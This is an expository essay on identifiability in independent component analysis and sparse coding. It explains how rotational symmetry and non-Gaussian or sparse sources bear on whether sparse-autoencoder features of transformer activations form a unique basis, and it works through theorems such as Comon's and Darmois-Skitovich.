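# Identifiability from non-Gaussian and sparse sources, and whether it gives neural network features a non-arbitrary basis

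## Rotations, hidden sources and what it means to identify them

A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters predict exactly the same data, so that unlimited data would determine their values. This matters most for models with hidden variables, which explain measurements by causes that nobody observes directly. The simplest such model is linear. It treats each observation x, a list of numbers, as a mixture x = As, where the vector s holds the hidden variables, or sources, and the mixing matrix A sets how much of each source enters each measurement. The investigator has x and wants to find both A and s. Two well-known families of methods are independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for sources that vary independently, and sparse coding, which looks for sources that are mostly zero. Researchers now use a version of sparse coding to break a neural network's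 internal activity into parts that a person can understand, so they also face the problem of identifiability.

Let Q be any rotation matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so x = As = (AQ)(Qᵀs). A different mixing matrix, AQ, applied to different sources, Qᵀs, therefore reproduces the data exactly. Every rotation gives such an alternative, so if one set of axes is right and the others wrong, the reason must be something other than fit to the data.

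Suppose two people are talking in a room with two microphones. One microphone picks up 2s₁ + s₂ and the other s₁ + 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two voices. When s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the microphones read 7 and 5. We can rotate the sources by 45 degrees to get t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2, which at this instant equal 4/√2 and −2/√2. With a new mixing matrix, the microphones pick up (3t₁ − t₂)/√2 and (3t₁ + t₂)/√2, which are again 7 and 5. This second description replaces the individual voices with a "sum signal" and a "difference signal". It gives the same readings as the first at every instant, so a longer recording will not refute it.

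Correlations can't distinguish the voices from the rotated signals either, because if the two voices are uncorrelated and equally loud, so are their sum and difference. But the voices are zero much more often than the rotated signals. When the second person falls silent, for example, s₂ is zero while t₁ and t₂ are both active. Theorems on sparse and non-Gaussian sources use differences of this kind to prove that only one set of axes is valid.

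Any invertible matrix M gives an alternative description of the same data, x = (AM)(M⁻¹s), and rotations are a special case. If the sources are uncorrelated, we can require them to have variance one and correlation zero in every description (the change of coordinates that achieves this for a set of data is called whitening). The only matrices M that then remain possible are rotations, counting reflections among them, so rotation is the ambiguity that still needs an argument to resolve.

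### Features in a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector, a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

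*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the picture that much interpretability work assumes. A feature is a direction in activation space together with the pattern of inputs on which it is active. The activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This is x = As again, with features in place of voices. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be linear, and it is an empirical hypothesis that this holds in real networks.

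The same work argued for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activity in one feature looks like faint activity in others. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress synthetic features into a narrow layer and then recover them, for instance five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it also represented extra ones at other angles, because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. This required a nonlinearity at the output. A purely linear version kept only the most important features, however sparse they were.

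If language models do something similar, the mixing matrix has more columns than rows, so inverting it cannot recover the sources. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a large one. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) write its typical form in two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z = σ(W(x − b)), where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ is a function that makes the code sparse. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as Dz + b. The columns of the dictionary D are its atoms, each a candidate feature direction, and there are far more of them than x has coordinates. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation. Sparsity comes either from a penalty on the size of the code or from TopK, which keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to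 zero and is currently the most popular choice.

Without sparsity, the rotation problem returns in full. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) derives this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of unit length. Its code for an activation h is Wᵀh and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. If W is replaced by WQ, where Q is a rotation, the reconstruction becomes WQQᵀWᵀh, which equals WWᵀh for every input, but every coordinate of the code may change. A linear classifier that uses the whole code can compensate by rotating its weights, but one restricted to a few coordinates cannot. A researcher who labels a single coordinate has the same restriction.

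So the sparsity requirement alone must determine the axes, and in some cases it cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The book concludes that an SAE should not be taken to reveal "the" unique feature basis.

### Why the residual stream has no special axes

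A symmetry in the residual stream makes the network's own coordinates there an arbitrary basis for its features.

Before a layer reads the residual vector, a transformer normalises it. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation R does not change a vector's length, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. The residual stream can therefore be rotated without changing the model's predictions, provided the weights are adjusted to match. *SliceGPT* (2024) stated this as a theorem, and Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, wrote it out matrix by matrix. If we replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, each layer receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before. If we replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, an output y becomes Ry, and addition still works because Rx + Ry = R(x +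 y). The matrix that turns the final vector into predictions also reads from the stream, so the same replacement leaves the predictions unchanged. The only condition is that R must be the same throughout, because every layer adds to the same vector.

Many older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the rest. This is a small obstacle, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into neighbouring matrices.

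The symmetry also holds in practice. Gong and colleagues built a transformer of about a million parameters with random weights and rotated it. Rotating each matrix separately changed the predictions substantially, but a shared rotation left them essentially unchanged, with only a very small shift when LayerNorm replaced RMSNorm. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a shared rotation to a trained language model and found that its loss (its prediction error) changed far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, use this freedom to compress models. They rotate the stream until the least important directions line up with coordinates, then delete those coordinates.

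Inside a layer, by contrast, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and researchers call these coordinates neurons. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has therefore changed what the layer computes. Theus and colleagues sort the parts of a transformer by which changes of coordinates each allows. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows only reordering, while RMSNorm allows any rotation and a purely linear layer allows any invertible map. Neurons form a privileged basis, which is a set of directions singled out by something other than the analyst's choice. This gives a definite meaning to the question of whether features line up with neurons, though often they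 do not.

Training can single out particular axes in the residual stream even though the network's function does not. Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for updating weights) that scales each coordinate's step using a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that if the coordinates are reordered or their signs flipped, Adam's steps change in the same way. This fails for a general rotation, because rotating does not commute with squaring. Singh trained pairs of networks that began as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Under Adam the pairs diverged at the first step, while under plain gradient descent they stayed together up to rounding error. The residual stream also shows signs of preferred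 axes. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of its coordinates, a fourth-moment statistic that equals 3 for a Gaussian and grows with extreme values, and found it far above 3 until they applied a random rotation. They suspected Adam was the cause but were not sure. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, then trained GPT-2 models with several optimizers and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, saw the same contrast in a model of 12 million parameters. Kaul and colleagues also removed the extreme values, without hurting performance, by having the optimizer work in rotated coordinates. Because the same coordinates were extreme whatever the text, they suspected an artefact of the optimizer with no meaningful feature behind it. The axes that training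 singles out are therefore poor evidence of what the features are.

Despite the symmetry, some directions in the residual stream could still be special, because the shape of the data might distinguish them even though the architecture does not. Rotating the network moves every activation x to Rx, so the whole cloud of points rotates rigidly. If sparse features give the cloud long thin arms, the arms rotate with it, and each still corresponds to the same inputs. An SAE with its matrices rotated to match would produce exactly the same codes and the same error. The rotation in the microphone example is different because it changes the explanation of the data while leaving the data fixed.

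### Two meanings of "identifiable"

No method can identify sources completely. In the room with two microphones, one could swap the labels of the two speakers, flip the sign of a voice and its column of A, or double a voice and halve its column, all without changing the recordings. Fixing every source's variance at one removes the freedom of scale, leaving only signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In two dimensions there are eight signed permutations, compared with infinitely many rotations. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) regard this remaining ambiguity as generally impossible to resolve, and give the example of whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. Whether the ambiguity matters is a philosophical question, but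 mathematically, sources count as identified if they are unique up to order, sign and scale.

Their more important contribution is to separate two properties that usually go by one name. A model is *statistically identifiable* up to some group of simple transformations, such as signed permutations, if any two settings that achieve the lowest possible loss on unlimited data give representations that differ only by one of those transformations. *Structural identifiability* requires the representation from every such setting to match a variable u that took part in generating the data, again up to one of those transformations. Both definitions include a tolerance ε, since real models agree at best approximately.

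Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two answers that both match the truth match each other. The converse is false. Suppose that y depends on x along a curve, but researchers fit a straight line. Given enough data, they will all get the same line, so it is statistically identifiable, but it is not structurally identifiable because it doesn't match the true curve.

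In linear ICA the gap is easy to overlook. The theorems assume that the data came from a linear mixture of independent sources, and under that assumption any decomposition into independent parts recovers those sources. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues note that few or no results for linear ICA establish the statistical property without the structural one. But if the data arose in some other way, a decomposition into independent parts may not exist, and the theorems guarantee nothing.

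Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello define identifiability for SAEs in the statistical sense, which requires independent training runs on unlimited data to yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation. They set the structural sense aside because checking it requires access to the true concepts, while checking the statistical sense only requires comparing runs. They add that runs must agree if they are to recover the truth, which seems right, since runs that disagree cannot all be correct. But agreement is not sufficient, because two runs share their architecture, training data and sparsity rule, and could well share a mistake.

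In the microphone example, the sources were two actual speakers in the room. A language model computes its activations from the text, by arithmetic that anyone with the weights can inspect, rather than by drawing hidden sources at random and mixing them. People therefore disagree about what the "true" sources would be. They might be properties of the text or quantities that later layers use, and neither has to match the sparsest description of the activations.

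The question has two parts. The first is whether the distribution of a network's activations determines a single set of directions, up to order, sign and scale. The second is whether, if it does, the network uses those directions in its computation or they are only a compact way for an observer to describe the network.

The kinds of evidence differ greatly in what they can establish. Proofs can establish which properties of the sources would rule out every other rotation, and impossibility proofs show what happens to these guarantees when the mixing is nonlinear, but no proof can show that a real network meets its assumptions. Measurements of activations bear on whether it does, as do experiments on artificial data, where the experimenter planted the features and can check the answer directly. Repeated training tests only whether runs agree, while changing the text, the network or the dictionary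 size helps to tell whether a stable set of directions comes from the network or from the analyst's choices. Econometricians were already debating hidden structure and identification by 1950. Philosophers studying symmetry have long disagreed about whether two descriptions that no observation could tell apart describe two situations or one.

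## Proofs for independent sources: why non-Gaussian shape fixes the axes

Correlations determine the sources only up to a rotation. Independent component analysis also assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so that learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the others. This is much stronger than zero correlation. If the sources are also non-Gaussian, independence rules out every rotation except those that reorder the sources or flip their signs.

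### What the covariance leaves open

Suppose the two voices in the microphone example are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The microphones record 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂, so each reading has variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The mixing matrix has four unknown entries, but the two variances and the covariance give only three equations, which leaves an angle of rotation undetermined. The matrix for the sum and difference signals, whose rows are (3, −1)/√2 and (3, 1)/√2, gives the same variances and covariance.

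The shortfall grows quickly with the number of sources. With k sources and k measurements, the matrix has k² entries and the covariance gives k(k + 1)/2 equations, which leaves k(k − 1)/2 unknowns. For k = 1,000, that is 499,500 unknowns out of a million.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows why whitening leaves only a rotation to find. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, A is the mixing matrix and the sources have variance one, then Σ = AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2), which gives a new mixing matrix A′ = Σ^(−1/2)A. Since A′A′ᵀ is the identity, A′ must be a rotation. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, points out that searching only rotations misses nothing, since any solution for the whitened data converts back into one for the original data.

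If the sources are Gaussian, the search cannot go any further, because every angle explains the data equally well. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance one is proportional to exp(−s₁²/2) · exp(−s₂²/2) = exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change, so the rotated sources are again independent Gaussians with variance one.

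### Two independent mixtures of the same source

A rotation that mixes independent non-Gaussian sources makes them dependent. Let s₁ and s₂ be two fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but dependent, because if the sum is 2, both coins came up +1 and the difference must be 0. The sum and difference of the two voices are dependent too, because both are large in magnitude when one person speaks loudly and the other is silent.

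In the early 1950s, Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich separately proved a theorem about two weighted sums, L₁ and L₂, of the same independent variables Y₁, …, Yₖ. If L₁ and L₂ are independent of each other, then every Yⱼ that has a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable Y is φ(u), the average of exp(iuY), where i is the square root of −1 and u is any real number. Two variables with the same φ at every u have the same distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so the logarithms add. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the logarithm is −σ²u²/2. Conversely, any variable for which this logarithm is quadratic near u = 0 is Gaussian.

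The simplest case shows how the argument works. Suppose Y₁ + Y₂ and Y₁ − Y₂ are independent, and let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of Y₁ and Y₂. For any numbers u and v,

u(Y₁ + Y₂) + v(Y₁ − Y₂) = (u + v)Y₁ + (u − v)Y₂.

Because Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, the logarithm for this expression is ψ₁(u + v) + ψ₂(u − v). Because the sum and difference are independent too, it must also split into a part that depends only on u and a part that depends only on v:

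ψ₁(u + v) + ψ₂(u − v) = f(u) + g(v).

Repeated subtraction now removes every function except ψ₁. If u and v both increase by the same amount, u − v stays the same, so subtracting the old equation from the new one cancels ψ₂. Changing v alone and subtracting again cancels f, and changing u alone cancels g. These three successive subtractions leave the third-order difference of ψ₁, which must be zero for all step sizes. A continuous function with this property is a polynomial of degree at most two, so Y₁ is Gaussian. The same argument works for Y₂.

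More sources require more rounds of subtraction, so the function that remains could be a polynomial of higher degree. Józef Marcinkiewicz published a theorem in 1939 that rules this out. It states that if the logarithm of a characteristic function is a polynomial near zero, its degree is at most two. Forré considers this theorem the most important analytic ingredient of the theory.

### Comon's theorem

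Suppose two analysts whiten the same data and each finds a set of independent sources with variance one, s and y. Both sets are rotations of the same whitened data, so y = Qs for some rotation Q. If Q is a signed permutation, the analysts have found the same sources up to order and sign. Otherwise, at least one source in s contributes to two entries of y. Those entries are independent, so that source is Gaussian by the Darmois-Skitovich theorem.

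The columns of Q are perpendicular, so if all but one had a single non-zero entry, the last would too. A rotation that mixes any source therefore mixes at least two, so the analysts can disagree only if at least two sources are Gaussian.

Pierre Comon published this result in 1994, although a forerunner of the idea appeared in econometrics in 1950. If the mixing matrix is invertible, the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the data determine the matrix and the sources up to order, sign and scale. Younes describes the theorem as a rephrasing of Darmois and Skitovich, and notes that its second part is useful in practice. An analyst only has to check that every pair of recovered components is independent, rather than that all of them are jointly independent, because the argument above compares only two entries of y at a time.

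### Non-Gaussian data with no special axes

A common summary of all this is that non-Gaussianity breaks the rotational symmetry. That is wrong, because it leaves out independence.

By the Herschel-Maxwell theorem, if the coordinates of a random vector are independent and its distribution is unchanged by every rotation, then the coordinates are Gaussian. John Herschel used the idea in 1850 for measurement errors, and James Clerk Maxwell later used it for the velocities of gas particles. *A Proof of the Herschel-Maxwell Theorem* (Mukherjee, 2017) includes a short derivation for variables with a finite mean. Independence and rotation invariance together require φ(s)φ(t) = φ(√(s² + t²)), where φ is the characteristic function of each coordinate. The logarithm of φ is therefore additive in s², so it is a multiple of s² and the coordinates are Gaussian.

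Without independence, the conclusion fails. If a point is chosen at random on a circle, with every angle equally likely, its distribution is the same after any rotation. Mukherjee shows that the coordinates of any such distribution are uncorrelated if their variances are finite. Each coordinate of the point on the circle is far from Gaussian. It never exceeds the radius, and its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian) is −1.5. The coordinates are also strongly dependent, because when one reaches the radius the other must be zero.

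Heavy-tailed data can also lack special axes. For example, two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance can share a volume that changes at random, so that both are loud at the same times and quiet at the same times. Rotating the two Gaussians doesn't change their joint distribution, and the volume multiplies both coordinates equally, so rotating the result doesn't change its distribution either. If the volume is the square root of an exponential variable, every direction has exactly the same Laplace distribution, a standard model of a sparse signal, with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

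In the shared-volume example, the coordinates are dependent because a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely, so their probabilities do not multiply. Any value of one can still occur with any value of the other. *Maxwell and the normal distribution* (2017) calls this "value independence", which does not involve probabilities and does not imply probabilistic independence. Confusion between the two is as old as the theorem. Herschel's derivation requires the probabilities to multiply, but according to the paper, he misdescribed this assumption in a footnote.

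A network's activations can therefore be non-Gaussian without having natural axes. If some inputs produce larger activation vectors than others, that alone could create heavy tails in every direction. Evidence for natural axes has to show that the shape of the distribution differs between directions, or better, that the activations along some set of directions vary independently.

### Two Laplace sources

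Two independent Laplace sources do have special axes, and we can calculate how they show up. The excess kurtosis of a Laplace variable is 3. If we combine independent sources of variance one using weights w₁, w₂, … whose squares add up to one, the excess kurtosis of the combination is

w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …,

where κ₁, κ₂, … are the excess kurtoses of the sources. Projecting two Laplace sources onto a direction at angle t gives weights cos t and sin t, so the excess kurtosis is 3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t). It equals 3 along either axis and falls to 1.5 halfway between them. The table compares this with the distributions that have no special axes.

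| Angle of the projection | Independent Laplace sources | Laplace with a shared volume | Points on a circle | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.625 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.875 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

At 0°, each coordinate in the first two distributions is Laplace with the same variance, so the distributions differ only in how the coordinates vary together. For two independent sources, the squared coordinates have covariance 0 along the true axes and 1.5 after a 45° rotation. With a shared volume, the covariance is 1 at every angle, so no rotation can make the coordinates independent.

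The formula suggests that we can find the sources by rotating until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. Forré proves that this works for any number of independent sources with finite fourth moments, as long as at least one has non-zero excess kurtosis. The directions that maximise the absolute excess kurtosis are exactly the axes of the sources for which it is largest. Practical algorithms such as FastICA search for non-Gaussian directions for similar reasons. The formula also shows why mixtures look Gaussian. Mixing n Laplace sources with equal weights gives an excess kurtosis of only 3/n.

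Kurtosis, however, can miss non-Gaussian sources that the theorem covers. Forré considers a source that equals zero with probability 1 − 2p and otherwise takes the value +a or −a, each with probability p. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p). This is 97 if the source is active 1% of the time, but exactly 0, the same as a Gaussian, if it is active a third of the time. If every source were active a third of the time, a search based on kurtosis could not find the axes, even though Comon's theorem guarantees that they are unique. The theorem requires only that the sources are not Gaussian, and it applies even if their variance is infinite.

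### Several Gaussian sources, noise, and more sources than dimensions

Comon's theorem covers the case of equally many sources and measurements, with no noise. Abram Kagan, Yuri Linnik and C. R. Rao had already proved a more general theorem in a 1973 monograph, and Forré derives the rest of the theory from it. Suppose that x = As and x = Bt both describe the same data, that the sources in each are independent and not constant, and that neither matrix has a column of zeros or two parallel columns. Then every column of B is either a multiple of some column of A or belongs to a Gaussian source. The theorem excludes parallel columns because two sources that move the data along the same line can be merged into one, so they can't be separated.

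It follows that if three of ten sources are Gaussian, the data still determine the mixing-matrix columns for the other seven, up to order, sign and scale. If the mixing matrix is invertible, the data also determine the three-dimensional subspace that the Gaussian sources occupy, but not the axes within it.

Gaussian noise in the measurements behaves like a few extra Gaussian sources, so the columns of the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable even if the noise is correlated across measurements and has unknown covariance. However, the noise can leave the distributions of the sources ambiguous. Suppose a measurement consists of a coin flip worth ±1 plus Gaussian noise. We could model the coin flip as the source and the rest as noise, or treat the whole measurement as the source and assume there is no noise. Both models fit, and the source is non-Gaussian in each.

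Forré removes this ambiguity by requiring the sources to be "Gaussian-free", which means that no independent Gaussian part can be split off them. He proves that every random variable is the sum of a Gaussian-free part and independent Gaussian noise, and that this split is unique apart from a constant shift. The requirement is therefore largely a convention that assigns all Gaussian variation to the noise. If both models follow it, and the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent, then they have the same columns, source distributions and noise covariance, up to order, scale and shift. Laplace sources satisfy the condition, and so does any source whose values have an upper or lower limit, which would include the strength of a feature that can be absent but never negative. Even when the source distributions are known, the noise still hides the individual values.

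To cover superposition, the proofs must also be extended to more sources than dimensions. In this case the results differ for three properties, which Eriksson and Koivunen's *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* defines separately. A model is *identifiable* if the data determine its mixing matrix, *unique* if they also determine the distributions of the sources, and *separable* if a linear operation can recover the sources themselves, all up to the usual ambiguities. The paper establishes conditions for complex-valued signals, which are common in wireless communications. This required extending the Darmois-Skitovich theorem to complex variables.

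With more sources than dimensions, a model can be identifiable without being separable. Suppose three independent Laplace sources act in a plane along directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. No two directions are parallel, so the general theorem applies and the data determine all three directions. But the first direction minus the second plus the third equals zero, so adding any number c to s₁ and s₃ while subtracting it from s₂ leaves the observation unchanged. A single data point therefore does not determine the source values. Forré's result about the distributions of the sources does not apply because it requires linearly independent columns, and a plane can contain at most two linearly independent directions.

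If a neural network's features were independent and non-Gaussian, and added up linearly, the activations would determine the features' directions, even in superposition and without assuming sparsity. Working out which features are active on a particular input would need a further assumption, usually sparsity. Sparsity also leads to uniqueness proofs that do not require independence.

### Identifying Gaussian sources from a sparse mixing matrix

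All of these results rely on the distribution of the sources. Assumptions about the mixing matrix A can instead identify the sources, even when all of them are Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some sources do not reach some of the measurements, so A contains many zeros. Most rotations would fill in those zeros, so the method looks for the matrix with the fewest non-zero entries among all those that reproduce the covariance.

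They prove that the answer is unique up to the order and sign of the columns under three conditions. Any two sources must affect sets of measurements that differ in more than one member. Some reordering of the matrix's rows and columns must make every entry above the diagonal zero. The covariance must not satisfy any equation by numerical coincidence, a condition that holds with probability one if the non-zero entries come from a continuous distribution.

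Zeros in the mixing matrix can constrain the covariance. Suppose the first source affects all three measurements, while the second affects only the second measurement and the third only the third. The second and third measurements are then correlated only through the first source, so the covariances must satisfy Σ₁₁Σ₂₃ = Σ₁₂Σ₁₃. A mixing matrix with zeros in different positions would generally produce covariances that violate this equation.

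Ng and colleagues also prove that their method needs the condition on differing sets. Suppose there are two measurements, x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. The first source affects both measurements and the second affects only x₂, so the sets differ in only one member. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). But x₁ = (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and x₂ = √2 t₂ give the same covariance. Both mixing matrices have three non-zero entries, so neither the covariance nor the number of non-zero entries can distinguish them. The original microphone example is even worse, because both voices reach both microphones and the mixing matrix has no zeros.

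This result is of limited help with the residual stream because it assumes zeros in the mixing matrix, whereas sparse coding assumes zeros in the sources. A zero in the matrix means that a source has no effect on a particular measured coordinate. Rotating the measurements would generally destroy these zeros but would not change the sources' values. Assuming a sparse mixing matrix therefore makes sense only if the measured coordinates are themselves meaningful. Coordinates that correspond to microphones are meaningful, and those that correspond to a network's neurons may be, but the architecture does not make the residual stream's coordinates meaningful.

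### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume that the exact distribution of the data is known, as it would be with infinitely many samples. With n samples from a Gaussian, the estimated excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/n), so it takes nearly 10,000 samples before a true value of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero. Weakly non-Gaussian sources can therefore be very hard to find even when they are identifiable. Dependence between successive samples is less of a problem. Forré points out that the sources must be independent of each other at each moment, but that each may depend on its own past, as speech does. This dependence affects how quickly averages converge, provided that they do converge. Language models can produce almost unlimited activations, so sample size is probably not the main obstacle to applying the theorems to them.

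Linear mixing is a more serious assumption, since with unrestricted nonlinear mixing independence no longer determines the sources.

The proofs assume that the sources are exactly independent, so they don't establish how far the recovered axes might move if the sources are only nearly independent. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) examines a natural way to relax this assumption, in which the sources fall into blocks and only the blocks are independent of each other. Any invertible change of coordinates within a block preserves this kind of independence, so it cannot select axes there. Separating the blocks from each other is also difficult. A version of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem for vectors has existed since 1962, but the paper shows that it is not sufficient to extend Comon's theorem to blocks. A block may contribute to a mixture through only some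 combinations of its variables, in which case the theorem forces those combinations to be Gaussian but does not fully determine the rest of the block's distribution.

When there are as many sources as dimensions and no noise, researchers can at least test for independence by finding the best candidate axes and checking whether the components are pairwise independent. If no set of axes passes, the model is wrong. If one set passes and at most one component is Gaussian, Comon's theorem guarantees that no other set would pass.

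Even then, the independent components need not be the variables that produced the data. Suppose one loudspeaker plays the sum of two independent recordings and another plays their difference, and microphones in the room pick up mixtures of the two loudspeaker signals. The analysis will return the recordings, because they are independent and the loudspeaker signals are not. If an investigator wanted to know what each loudspeaker was playing, this answer would be wrong, and repeating the analysis would give the same answer.

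## Proofs for sparse codes: when a dictionary larger than the space is unique

The features of a text are unlikely to be independent. A passage about chess, for example, is more likely than most to mention bishops. Uniqueness proofs for sparse codes allow such dependence. They assume instead that only a few sources are active at once, and some of the proofs allow more sources than dimensions. An observation is again a mixture, x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of m atoms in n dimensions. The code z is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its m entries are non-zero.

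### Atoms as intersections

Suppose there are three atoms in three-dimensional space, not all in one plane, and exactly two are active at a time. Every observation then lies on one of three planes, one for each pair of atoms. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along the line through atom 1. The other two intersections give the other two atoms. An analyst who doesn't know the dictionary can therefore find the planes from the data and recover the atoms from their intersections, up to order, sign and length.

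When k atoms are active, observations that share an active set lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The data lie on a union of these subspaces, and the atoms are where the subspaces intersect. This argument depends only on where observations can lie, so it does not need independence. The strengths of atoms 1 and 2 could be strongly correlated, and one pair of atoms could be active together a thousand times as often as another, as long as the points spread out over each subspace.

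Having more atoms than dimensions can create false crossings, where the planes spanned by two pairs of atoms meet along a line that contains no atom. In three dimensions, any two distinct planes through the origin cross along a line, so with four atoms, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 generally has a false crossing with the plane of atoms 3 and 4. In four dimensions, two planes can meet only at the origin. If every set of four atoms is linearly independent (no atom in the set is a combination of the others), planes with no atom in common meet only at the origin, while planes that share an atom still cross along it. A dictionary in four dimensions can meet this condition with 5 atoms or with 5,000.

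The active sets also have to vary. Suppose atom 1 appears with atom 2 and with atom 3, but atoms 2 and 3 never appear together. The two planes reveal atom 1, but we could replace atom 2, d₂, with d₁ + d₂, because

a d₁ + b d₂ = (a − b) d₁ + b (d₁ + d₂),

which still uses only two atoms. If atoms 1 and 2 only ever appeared together, the data would determine neither. However, the data do not have to contain every combination. In the four-dimensional example, it would be enough for atom 1 to appear with atom 2, atom 2 with atom 3, and so on around a ring, because two of the observed planes would then cross at every atom.

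### Three atoms in a plane

Consider again three atoms in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If one atom is active at a time, the data fall on three lines, and no other three atoms fit. If two are active at a time, each pair spans the plane, so the data can fill it and sparsity alone no longer constrains the dictionary. Atoms at 10, 50 and 130 degrees, for example, would fit the data equally well, since any two of them also span the plane.

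The probabilities, which this argument ignores, may still identify the atoms. Suppose the three pairs are equally common and the strengths are independent Gaussians with variance one. The data are then a mixture of three Gaussian clouds, and their distribution determines the covariance matrix of each cloud. The cloud for atoms 1 and 2 has covariance d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ, and the other two have the same form. Adding the covariances of the two clouds that involve atom 1 and subtracting the third leaves 2d₁d₁ᵀ, which gives atom 1 up to sign. Assuming a distribution for the codes can therefore make the atoms identifiable when k-sparsity alone does not.

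### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Even if the data determine the dictionary D, an individual observation might have several sparse codes. Whether its sparse code is unique is easiest to study by assuming D is known. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the main results.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The three atoms in the plane have spark 3, because no two are parallel but all three together are dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no observation has two k-sparse codes. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes of the same observation, so that Dz = Dz′ and D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If it were not zero, some set of 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark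 is greater than 2k, so z = z′. The same condition prevented false crossings in four dimensions, where k was 2 and every set of four atoms was independent.

The spark cannot exceed n + 1, since any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with atoms drawn at random from a Gaussian reaches this maximum with probability one. Finding the spark of a particular dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

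*Mutual coherence*, μ, is easier to calculate. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, and it puts a lower limit on the spark. Suppose p atoms of unit length are dependent, so that some weighted sum of them is zero, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1. Now take the inner product of the sum with the atom that has this weight. That atom contributes 1, and the other p − 1 must cancel it, but each can contribute at most μ. Therefore (p − 1)μ is at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. It follows that k-sparse codes are unique whenever

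k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the plane example, μ is cos 60° = 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee correctly covers codes with one active atom but not two.

The *restricted isometry property* also deals with errors. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

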